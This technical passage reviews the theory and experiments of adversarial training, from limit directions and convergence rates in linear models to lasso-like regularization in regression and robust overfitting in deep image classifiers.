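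A dataset from Feng and Paudice shows this with two positive examples, x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2). Suppose both weights are positive. An ℓ∞ perturbation then lowers each score by ε(w₁ + w₂), as if each point had moved by ε to the left and by ε down. The worst score of x₁ is

$$\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)w_1+\left(\tfrac14-\varepsilon\right)w_2 .$$

The worst score of x₂ is w₂/4 higher than that of x₁, so x₁ alone determines the robust margin. A single point gets its highest score from the unit vector in its direction. The limit is therefore proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε) when ε is below 1/4.

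When ε ≥ 1/4, w₂ is zero in the limit, because a positive w₂ no longer raises the worst-case score of x₁. A negative w₂ lowers the clean score and lets the attacker lower it further.

| ε | Limit direction | Robust margin ρ* | Weight μ | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| 1/8 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.395 | 0.316 | 0.4375 | 0.553 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
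| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest possible ℓ∞ margin, γ∞, is 0.5. Training at ε = 1/8 increases the margin over that of the ordinary classifier but does not reach this maximum. The resulting classifier withstands an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.43, while the ordinary classifier does not. It fails at 0.45, which the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier still withstands.

In this example, the limit reaches the ℓ∞ max-margin direction when ε is half of γ∞. This can happen because the ℓ1 norm has a kink where a weight is zero, which keeps the weight at zero over a range of ε. With a perturbation norm whose dual is smooth, such as ℓ3, the direction usually keeps changing until ε reaches γp.

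Li and colleagues had already published a counterexample in an appendix. Their data consist of a positive example at (10, 1) and a negative one at (−10, −1). The ℓ2 max-margin direction is proportional to (10, 1), and the ℓ∞ max-margin direction is (1, 0), with a margin of 10. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training converges to a direction proportional to (19, 1), which lies strictly between the two.

Training does guarantee an ℓp margin above ε in the limit at every radius, because the robust margin is positive. The limit's ℓp margin lies between ε and γp, so it approaches γp as ε does, which is why the simplification becomes true at the top of the range. Tsilivis and colleagues add that at the largest separable ε, the max-margin problems all have the same solutions, whichever norm is used for the length of w.

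### The same result as a picture

Because adversarial training treats each example as a ball of possible examples, Li and colleagues describe the limit as an ordinary support vector machine on a dataset with a ball of radius ε around every point. A reader can therefore find the direction by drawing the points and their balls.

1. Reflect each negative example through the origin, so that every example counts as positive.
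2. Draw the allowed perturbations around each point. For ℓ∞ in the plane, these are squares with sides of length 2ε.
3. Take the convex hull of all the squares, the smallest convex region that contains them.
4. Find the point of the hull that is nearest to the origin in Euclidean distance.

The robust max-margin direction points from the origin to that nearest point, and the distance between them is ρ*. For the two-point dataset, the nearest point is the lower left corner of the square around x₁ as long as that corner lies above the horizontal axis. The corner reaches the axis at ε = 1/4. For larger ε, the nearest point is where the left side of the hull crosses the axis, so the direction stays at (1, 0).

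The balls for ℓ2 perturbations are round, so enlarging a region by a ball of radius ε moves its nearest point straight towards the origin by ε, without changing that point's direction. Enlarging the region by a square can change the direction, because a square isn't rotationally symmetric.

In either case, ε reaches γp when the hull touches the origin. A lemma in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a quick test that needs only the ordinary classifier. If ε is below the ℓp margin of the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, the data are robustly separable. The test can miss some robustly separable data. For the two points above, it certifies radii up to 0.417, but the data remain robustly separable up to 0.5.

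### How ℓ2 perturbations speed up convergence

Li and colleagues find how quickly w turns towards the ℓ2 max-margin direction, u₂, by splitting w into a part along u₂ and a part perpendicular to it. The error in direction is roughly the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of w.

The sideways part stays bounded because, as in ordinary training, the support vectors (the training examples nearest to the max-margin boundary) push w back when it leans too far. Li and colleagues measure the strength of this effect by a number α. Moving w in any sideways direction raises some support vector's score at a rate of at least α and lowers another's at least as fast. They show that the sideways part never gets longer than a constant K, of order (log n)/α, whatever the radius. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the whole input space, which requires at least as many support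 vectors as coordinates.

The part along u₂ grows roughly like log(t)/(γ2 − ε), faster than in ordinary training. In the simplest case, a single example with margin γ2 = 1, gradient flow from w = 0 gives the exact formula

$$\|w(t)\|=\frac{\ln\!\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^2t\big)}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The table gives the length for two training times.

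| ε | Length at t = 10,000 | Length at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| 0.95 | 65 | 156 |
| 0.98 | 80 | 300 |
| 0.998 | 20 | 805 |
| 0.9999 | 1.0 | 99 |

For any fixed ε, the length of w still eventually grows only logarithmically. The gain over ordinary training is a constant factor of γ₂/(γ₂ − ε), and the error in direction still shrinks like 1/log t. But if ε is too close to γ₂, the gradient has almost no component along u₂, and w has barely started to grow when training stops. The best gap between ε and γ₂ is about 2/√t, which gives a length of about 0.8√t.

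The theorem exploits this by choosing ε for a number of steps T fixed in advance. It relies on a lower bound for the length of w:

$$\|w_t\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma_2-\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\eta\,t\,(\gamma_2-\varepsilon)^2}{n^{1+1/\alpha}\log^2 t}\right).$$

The choice of ε printed in the theorem makes γ2 − ε equal to the square root of n^{1+1/α} log T/(ηT). The proof has log² T in place of log T. Neither works as written: the logarithm in the bound comes out as zero or negative, so the bound says nothing about the length. The 2019 preprint and the conference version share this slip. It is easy to repair. Taking

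$$\gamma_2-\varepsilon=\left(\frac{e\,n^{1+1/\alpha}\log^2T}{\eta\,T}\right)^{1/2}$$

makes the logarithm equal to 1, and the length of w is then at least 1/(γ2 − ε), which is of order √T/log T.

Dividing the bounded sideways part by this length gives an error in direction of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem states this rate for 1 minus the cosine, which is weaker than what the argument gives. The proof adds a term for the inner product of the sideways part with u₂, which is zero. Without that term, 1 minus the cosine is of order 1/T, and the distance between the two unit vectors is of order 1/√T. This matches the step count that Li and colleagues give for reaching a distance of δ with adversarial training, which is proportional to 1/δ², compared with e^{1/δ} for ordinary training.

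The clean training loss improves even more. Clean scores grow in proportion to ‖w‖, so after T steps the loss is about exp(−c√T/log T) for some constant c, compared with 1/T for ordinary training. Most of that drop comes from the length of w, which does not affect predictions.

### What the speed-up costs

The fast rate requires setting ε within about log T/√T of γ2 without exceeding it, so γ2 must be known very accurately. A support vector machine solver can compute γ2, but the same computation returns u₂, the direction that the training was supposed to find. Setting ε slightly too high is worse than setting it too low, because above γ2 the weights stop growing and settle at a finite point.

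A given ε is also good for only one T, and a run that continues past its planned end falls back to logarithmic growth. In the table, ε = 0.98 is nearly the best choice for t = 10,000. Continuing that run to t = 1,000,000 gives a length of 300, while a run with ε = 0.998 would have reached 805.

The constants are also large. With 100 examples, γ2 = 0.2, α = 0.5 and the largest step size the theorem allows, the repaired formula gives a positive ε only when T is above roughly 120 billion. This estimate ignores another constant that the proof absorbs into its notation. The result is more useful for explaining why a radius near γ2 helps than for choosing a radius.

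Training on clean data with the growing step sizes of Nacson and colleagues converges at a similar rate and requires no estimate of γ2. Li and colleagues acknowledged the similar rate in their preprint. The conference version omits this comparison, so its "exponentially faster" is relative only to ordinary training with fixed step sizes.

### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the linear theory on four points in the plane, with positive examples at (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) and negative examples at (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1). The ℓ2 max-margin direction is (0, 1), with γ2 = 1. They ran ordinary training with step size 1 and ℓ2 adversarial training with ε = 0.95 and step size 0.1, for 25,000 steps each.

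The robust loss in the adversarial run fell about as fast as the clean loss in the ordinary run. Adversarial training was far ahead on clean loss, and its weight vector grew much longer and turned towards (0, 1) much sooner. Its step size was a tenth of that used in ordinary training, so larger steps don't explain the advantage. But the experiment didn't vary the radius with T, so it confirms that a radius near γ2 speeds up training but doesn't confirm that the error falls like 1/√T.

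They then trained for 500,000 steps with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.5, and again with ℓp perturbations for p = 1,000, which closely approximate ℓ∞. The two runs behaved almost identically, which supports extending the theorem to ℓ∞. Both used a step size of 0.1. For p = 1,000, the theorem would have required a step size of around 10⁻¹⁴⁸, even in two dimensions, so its step-size condition is far stricter than necessary.

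On these four points, however, the ℓ2 max-margin, ℓ∞ max-margin and robust max-margin directions are all (0, 1). The experiment can therefore show how fast training converges, but not whether ℓ∞ perturbations change the direction. The (10, 1) example in the appendix shows by direct calculation that they do.

The neural network experiments used models with one hidden layer, trained to tell 2s from 9s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The hidden layers ranged from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 units. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, with a radius of 2.8 for ℓ2 perturbations and 0.1 for ℓ∞. The two radii are related because changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of exactly 2.8.

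Adversarial training lowered the clean training loss and raised the clean training accuracy faster than ordinary training. The speed-up shrank as the network's width increased. Li and colleagues suggested that wider networks separate the examples by a larger margin in the hidden layer, so ε must be larger to come close to that margin. To check this, they repeated the ℓ∞ runs with ε set to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The larger values gave a larger speed-up at every width, on both training and test images.

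That fits the linear theory, but the choice of step size could also explain it. All the runs used stochastic gradient descent with the same very small step size, 10⁻⁵. Perturbed examples have higher losses and so tend to produce larger gradients, which move the weights further per step. Ordinary training with a larger step size might have closed much of the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't report trying one. They also measured only clean loss and accuracy, so the MNIST runs don't show which solution the networks approached or how robust it was.

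## 2020 to 2023: Perturbations too large to separate the data, noisy labels and regression

When ε exceeds γp, every linear classifier fails on some perturbed training example. Whatever the weights w, at least one example has a score of no more than γp‖w‖p*, and an attack can lower that score by ε‖w‖p*. With the exponential loss and n examples, the robust loss is therefore at least

$$\frac1n\,e^{(\varepsilon-\gamma_p)\|w\|_{p^*}} .$$

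This bound rises with the length of w, so the weights can't grow forever as they do on robustly separable data, and the robust loss has a finite minimizer. If no linear classifier separates the clean data, the robust loss has a finite minimizer at every positive radius.

### An explicit penalty

Li and colleagues proved that this minimizer, ŵ, also minimizes the clean loss L plus a penalty λ‖w‖p*, for some positive λ. The worst attack lowers every score by the same amount, so with the exponential loss it multiplies every term by the same factor:

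$$L_{\text{rob}}(w)=e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}L(w),\qquad \log L_{\text{rob}}(w)=\log L(w)+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

Setting the gradient of the second expression to zero gives ∇L(ŵ) + εL(ŵ)g = 0, where g is the gradient of the norm. This is also the condition for a minimum of the penalized clean loss with λ = εL(ŵ). (The λ in Li and colleagues' proof is too large by a factor of exp(ε‖ŵ‖p*).)

Since λ depends on the solution, nobody can compute it before training. The equivalence also relies on the exponential loss. With the logistic loss, the common factor doesn't come out, and penalized clean training generally has a different solution.

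Below γp, the limit direction depends partly on the ℓ2 norm that gradient descent introduces. Above γp, any method that minimizes the robust loss reaches the same solution, provided the minimizer is unique. Li and colleagues state that it always is. That is true for p strictly between 1 and ∞, but it can fail for ℓ∞ perturbations. If two input coordinates are identical, moving positive weight from one to the other changes neither the scores nor the ℓ1 norm, so the choice among these minimizers still depends on the optimizer.

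### Two points on a line

Take two training points, 1 and 3, both labelled +1. There is a single weight w, and γp is 1 for every p. For positive w the robust loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}+e^{-(3-\varepsilon)w}\right).$$

Between ε = 1 and ε = 2, setting the derivative to zero gives w = ½ ln((3 − ε)/(ε − 1)).

| ε | Minimizer w | Robust loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None, w diverges | Approaches 0 | None |
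| 1 | None, w diverges | Approaches 0.5 | None |
| 1.1 | 1.472 | 0.610 | 0.133 |
| 1.5 | ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.549 | 0.877 | 0.577 |
| 1.9 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 1.562 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 | ε |

Any positive w labels both clean points correctly, so for ε between 1 and 2, a larger radius only makes the classifier less confident. From ε = 2 on, the weight is zero and the output is the same for every input, so an attack can't change it, but it is useless for classification.

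A positive weight w would still have been better at ε = 2, because it classifies the point at 3 correctly under every allowed perturbation. Training does not reach one because it minimizes the exponential loss, not the number of errors. The worst scores of the two points are −w and w, and a positive weight increases the loss on the first more than it decreases the loss on the second.

In general, w = 0 is optimal when ε is at least the ℓp norm of the average of the vectors yx. If the two classes have the same number of examples, this norm is half the distance between the class means. The threshold is the same for the logistic loss. In that case, a robust loss stuck at ln 2 (about 0.693) is a sign that ε is too large.

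### The precursor: a shared attack budget

In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) found a case in which robustness is exactly equivalent to a norm penalty. The sizes of their attacker's perturbations, summed over the whole training set, can be at most c. If the data are not separable, the worst total hinge loss equals the clean total plus c‖w‖p*, for every w.

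Because the data are not separable, some example always has a score of zero or less, where the hinge loss is linear. An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget c on that example raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖p*. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise it further, because no example's loss rises faster than ‖w‖p* per unit of perturbation.

Adversarial training allows each example to be perturbed separately by up to a fixed size c. Xu and colleagues considered this overly conservative because the total perturbation across n examples can then reach nc. They observed that an ordinary regularized classifier often does better than one trained this way when the noise is not adversarial.

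### Regression: an exact fit up to a threshold

In linear regression, y is a number to predict and the loss is the squared error. An attack pushes the prediction further from y on whichever side it already lies, so the worst loss on an example is

$$\big(|y-\langle w,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big)^2 .$$

In linear regression with more coordinates than examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the exact fit with the smallest ℓp* norm minimizes the robust loss for every positive ε up to a threshold, but not for any larger ε. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which tends to use few coordinates. Unlike in separable classification,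 the attack's norm alone determines the solution, even when ε is tiny.

The threshold is

$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|},$$

where α_i is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as y_i changes. Suppose that training accepts an error of one small unit on example i. It can then shorten w by |α_i| units, which reduces the damage from attacks by ε|α_i| on each of the n examples. The trade pays off only if nε|α_i| is greater than 1.

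The change can be sudden, as with a single example that has y = 1 and an input of ℓ2 length 1. The best w is the input times some number a, and the worst loss is the square of |1 − a| + ε|a|. The minimum is at a = 1, an exact fit, for ε below 1 and at a = 0 for ε above 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so it approaches both extremes without reaching either. With more examples, there is usually a range of radii between the exact fit and w = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues found that zero is optimal once ε reaches ‖Σ y_i x_i‖p/Σ|y_i|. If the labels are ±1, this is the same threshold as for classification, and it equals 2 for the points 1 and 3.

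In simulations with 60 examples and 200 coordinates, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while the errors of ridge regression and the lasso (which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error) approached zero gradually. The threshold generally rose with the number of coordinates per example, and Ribeiro and colleagues connect this to better robustness through a bound on how much an attack raises the root-mean-square test error. But the threshold cancels out of that bound, leaving the size of the test attack times ‖ŵ‖p*, so extra coordinates improve the guarantee only by allowing a smaller ‖ŵ‖p*.

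### The link to the lasso

On a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and 10 variables, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the radius and the penalty varied. Expanding the square in the robust loss shows why. Write r_i for the error y_i − ⟨w,x_i⟩. The average worst loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 .$$

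Suppose every y is positive, every input coordinate averages zero, and w is small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every r_i is at least zero, and the average of |r_i| equals the average of y for every such w. The last two terms then depend on w only through its ℓ1 norm, so the solution is also a lasso solution for some λ. Without these conditions, the two solutions match only approximately, even for inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

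Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso, because its radius ε can be set without knowing the noise level. The usual guarantee for the lasso requires a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in y, which is rarely known. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar bound on prediction error for ℓ∞ adversarial training when ε is larger than 3‖Σ e_i x_i‖∞/Σ|e_i|, where e_i is the noise in example i. Doubling all the noise leaves this ratio unchanged. On a wheat genetics dataset, they chose ε by replacing the unknown noise with random numbers, and the result was comparable to a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

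With Gaussian noise and enough data, this radius, which protects against noise, is above the threshold for an exact fit, so training with it does not fit the noise exactly.

### Early stopping without adversarial training

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, asked how much robustness ordinary training provides if it stops at the right moment. They trained on clean data and applied attacks only at test time. Their inputs were Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and they assumed unlimited data, which removes the effect of label noise. Starting from zero, gradient flow then follows

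$$w(t)=\big(I-e^{-t\Sigma}\big)w_0,$$

where I is the identity matrix and w₀ holds the true weights.

For ℓ2 attacks of any size, some point on this path has a robust error at most 1.6862 times the lowest possible. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best point on the path is optimal. Training to the end can give an arbitrarily larger robust error, because the norm of w₀ may be too large.

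For other attacks, every predictor on the path can have a much larger robust error than the best predictor. One of the paper's examples has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 and true weights (1/√m, 1), where m is large. The attacker can move the first coordinate by up to ε√m but the second by only ε/√m, with an ellipse limiting combinations of the two. A robust predictor drops the first weight, because it adds little accuracy and accounts for most of the attacker's effect on the prediction. Gradient flow scales both weights by the same factor, so it can't drop only the first. For m = 100 and ε = 1, the formula for the robust squared error gives 0.91 at the best stopping time and 0.036 for the weights (0, 1).

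Early stopping can fail as badly against ℓ∞ attacks in high dimensions. Scetbon and Dohmatob's remedy is to estimate w₀ and Σ first, and then minimize a simple upper bound on the robust error that includes the attack's dual norm. With unlimited data, the result is within a factor of 1.1124 of optimal for any norm. (Early stopping also helps adversarially trained deep networks, where the problem is overfitting to a finite training set, which this analysis excludes.)

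### Wrong labels

A few wrong labels are enough to make separable data inseparable, so the guarantees of Charles and colleagues and of Li and colleagues no longer apply. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) allowed wrong labels in any pattern. They measured robust error, the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Their benchmark, OPT, is the lowest robust error of any linear classifier.

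They instead required the density of the inputs, in any two-dimensional projection, to be bounded above everywhere and bounded away from zero near the origin. The standard Gaussian satisfies both conditions. The table gives the guaranteed robust error in d dimensions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Training loss | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | √OPT | d^(1/4) √OPT + d^(1/2) OPT |
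| Sigmoidal (not convex) | OPT | d^(1/4) OPT at worst |

The square root arises because the length of w affects two parts of the loss in opposite ways. The best linear classifier, scaled to length ρ, misclassifies a share OPT of the examples under attack, and each of these can add a loss of about ρ. A short w limits this loss but leaves many correctly classified examples with low scores and substantial losses. Only examples farther than about 1/ρ from the boundary after the attack have a negligible loss, and the share of examples closer than that is roughly 1/ρ. The total loss is about ρ·OPT + 1/ρ, which is smallest, at about 2√OPT, when ρ = 1/√OPT.

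The sigmoidal loss avoids this conflict because it never exceeds 2, however wrong the score is. Zou and colleagues also rescale w to unit ℓp* norm after every step, so training can't lower the loss by changing the length of w.

If OPT is 1%, the logistic guarantee for ℓ2 is about 10%, ignoring constants. For ℓ∞ with the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image, it is about 81%, which is worse than guessing. The results are better if every input, including mislabeled ones, lies farther than ε from the best classifier's boundary. The logistic guarantee is then proportional to OPT, with a factor that grows as ε approaches the smallest of these distances.

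The assumptions restrict the results further than the table suggests:

- The logistic result requires every input to have ℓp length at most 1. For ℓ2 this conflicts with the density conditions in high dimensions, because they give every coordinate a minimum variance and the average squared length then grows with d. As stated, the ℓ2 guarantee covers only a limited number of dimensions.
- The sigmoidal result for ℓ∞ requires a radius of at most about d^(−3/4) and a clean error of at most about ε/d for the best robust classifier. With 784 coordinates, that allows roughly one wrong label in 100,000, before constants.
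- OPT can't be small unless ε is. About 8% of standard Gaussian inputs lie within 0.1 of any given plane through the origin, so at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 no linear classifier has a robust error below 8%.

The guarantees also apply to some iterate during training, not necessarily the last, so finding a good one takes separate validation data.

Other algorithms do better under different conditions. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) shows that robust learning is efficient for any ℓp perturbation and any input distribution if the wrong labels are random flips. For arbitrary wrong labels, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns a classifier whose clean error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a small chosen amount a. The share of inputs that a perturbation of size ε can push across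 the classifier's boundary is at most proportional to ε. The algorithm needs about d^(1/a²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, or d^100 for a = 0.1.

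## 2020: Robust overfitting is found in deep networks

Deep networks overfit in a way that the theory of linear classifiers does not predict. After a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training set but makes the network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on four image datasets and called it robust overfitting.

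Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The network was a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the basic width. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the step size by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images shortly after the first reduction in step size and 51.4% by the end of training.

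### The best and the last checkpoint

The table compares the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, with the average robust test error over the last five epochs. These figures are from 2020, and later networks do much better. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

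| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, last | Clean test error, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% to 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% to 45.9% |
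| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% to 63.2% |

Most rows are for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, but the CIFAR-10 result with ℓ∞ perturbations uses a Wide ResNet and ImageNet uses a 50-layer ResNet. Rice and colleagues give three different values for the ImageNet ℓ2 radius (76/255, 128/255 and 3), but only 3 makes sense for an attack that takes seven steps of size 0.5.

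In the SVHN and CIFAR-10 rows, test error on clean (unperturbed) images fell slightly while robust test error rose. In the ImageNet runs, clean error rose too, by 13 and 23 points, but these runs are the least controlled. Rice and colleagues continued training from networks that another group had released, and had no record of how long that group had trained the ℓ∞ one. The ℓ∞ network's final robust error also had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs.

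Ordinary training rarely has this problem. Practitioners often save the best checkpoint in ordinary training too, but Rice and colleagues note that it tends to come at the end. The long CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues fits this pattern. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs of adversarial training, it correctly classified 84% of the training images under attack but only 43% of the test images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy always stayed below 10 points.

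On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, robust overfitting is mild at a radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger radii, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). The effect of the radius might also explain why the ℓ2 rises in the table are smaller on SVHN and both CIFAR datasets. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 128/255. Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that training overfits against a strong attack but not against a weak one.

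### Timing and the step size

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust test error dips when the step size first drops, then starts to climb. But robust overfitting doesn't require a drop, and a small step size seems to be enough. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a step size of 0.01, which the CIFAR runs reach only after their first drop, and robust overfitting began before any drop. With ℓ2 perturbations, it began after the ninth epoch. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, kept the step size at 0.01 throughout training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Robust test accuracy still declined, and did so faster at larger perturbation radii.

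Rice and colleagues also tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, including a linear and a cosine decay. All four still led to robust overfitting, and none produced a checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's best. With the abrupt schedule, using a step size of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the drop slightly reduced the best robust error of a ResNet-18, from 46.7% to 46.0%.

Robust overfitting can go unnoticed in a short training run. Rice and colleagues trained a network on single-step FGSM perturbations for 200 epochs, and its robust error rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end. A 50-epoch run with a step size that rose and then fell finished at 53.2%, with no visible overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which an FGSM-trained network fails against stronger attacks even on its own training images. Robust overfitting appears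 only on new images, and under the same attack used in training.

### How much early stopping explains

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Choosing it by its test error, as in the table, makes the result look slightly too good. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used those to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet-18. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set.

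This changed how newer algorithms compared with plain PGD training. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%, so the published result had depended on stopping early. The best checkpoint from plain PGD training had an error of 42.3% with the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES result. Under the slightly stronger attack that Rice and colleagues used, the error was 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES.

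Rice, Wong and Kolter concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms. That is a broad claim, since their only detailed comparison was with TRADES. But that comparison does show that comparing two training methods means little unless both use the same stopping rule.

They then tested the usual remedies for overfitting, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. They tuned the strength of the penalties and of the first two augmentations below.

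| Remedy | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, last |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanks out a random patch) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(An appendix gives 51.4% as the last error for the ℓ2 penalty, but the 8.8-point rise printed next to it fits only 55.2%.)

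Stronger penalties removed the gap between training and test error only by making the network do badly on both. Training on extra unlabeled images, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, and it still needed early stopping to do so. With the extra images, robust test error didn't climb steadily but varied by almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled.

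Using a smaller network doesn't prevent robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of the Wide ResNet and found a large gap in error between the best and last checkpoints at every width they tried. Wider networks had lower error at both checkpoints. Doubling the usual width lowered the error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the last. This suggests that robust overfitting isn't simply a matter of too many parameters, since the wider network would then have done worse.

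### What later reduced it

One later remedy is to average the network's weights over the course of training and predict with the average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined this with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tested averaging on a Wide ResNet, using held-out images to choose checkpoints. Averaging lowered the robust error from 46.3% to 45.6% with the usual random cropping, and from 57.7% to 50.3% with no augmentation. They used stronger attacks than Rice and colleagues did in 2020, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

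Averaged weights still overfit, because the earlier, better weights gradually drop out of the average. With the settings of Rebuffi and colleagues, the average covers roughly the last ten epochs. Averaging works best when the successive networks are about equally robust but make different mistakes. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, keeps robust accuracy flat after the step size drops. Without averaging, its best checkpoint was about as robust as the best one from cropping, but averaging lowered CutMix's robust error to 42.5%, or 39.9% in a larger network.

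The method of Wu and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the weights as well as the images. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute adversarial images for the current weights.
2. Move the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, by at most about 1% of the length of each layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights.
4. Undo the move, then apply that gradient to the original weights.

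This favors solutions whose robust loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It adds about 8% to the training time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, it lowered the best robust error from 47.2% to 44.6% and the last from 55.6% to 45.3%, which removed most of the rise between them. On SVHN with ℓ2 perturbations, it also lowered both errors, but the rise grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points.

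More data has the largest effect on robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labeled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images labeled by a classifier. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) got the same effect with synthetic images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

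| Generated images | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 53.5% |
| 200,000 | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 35.3% | 35.5% |

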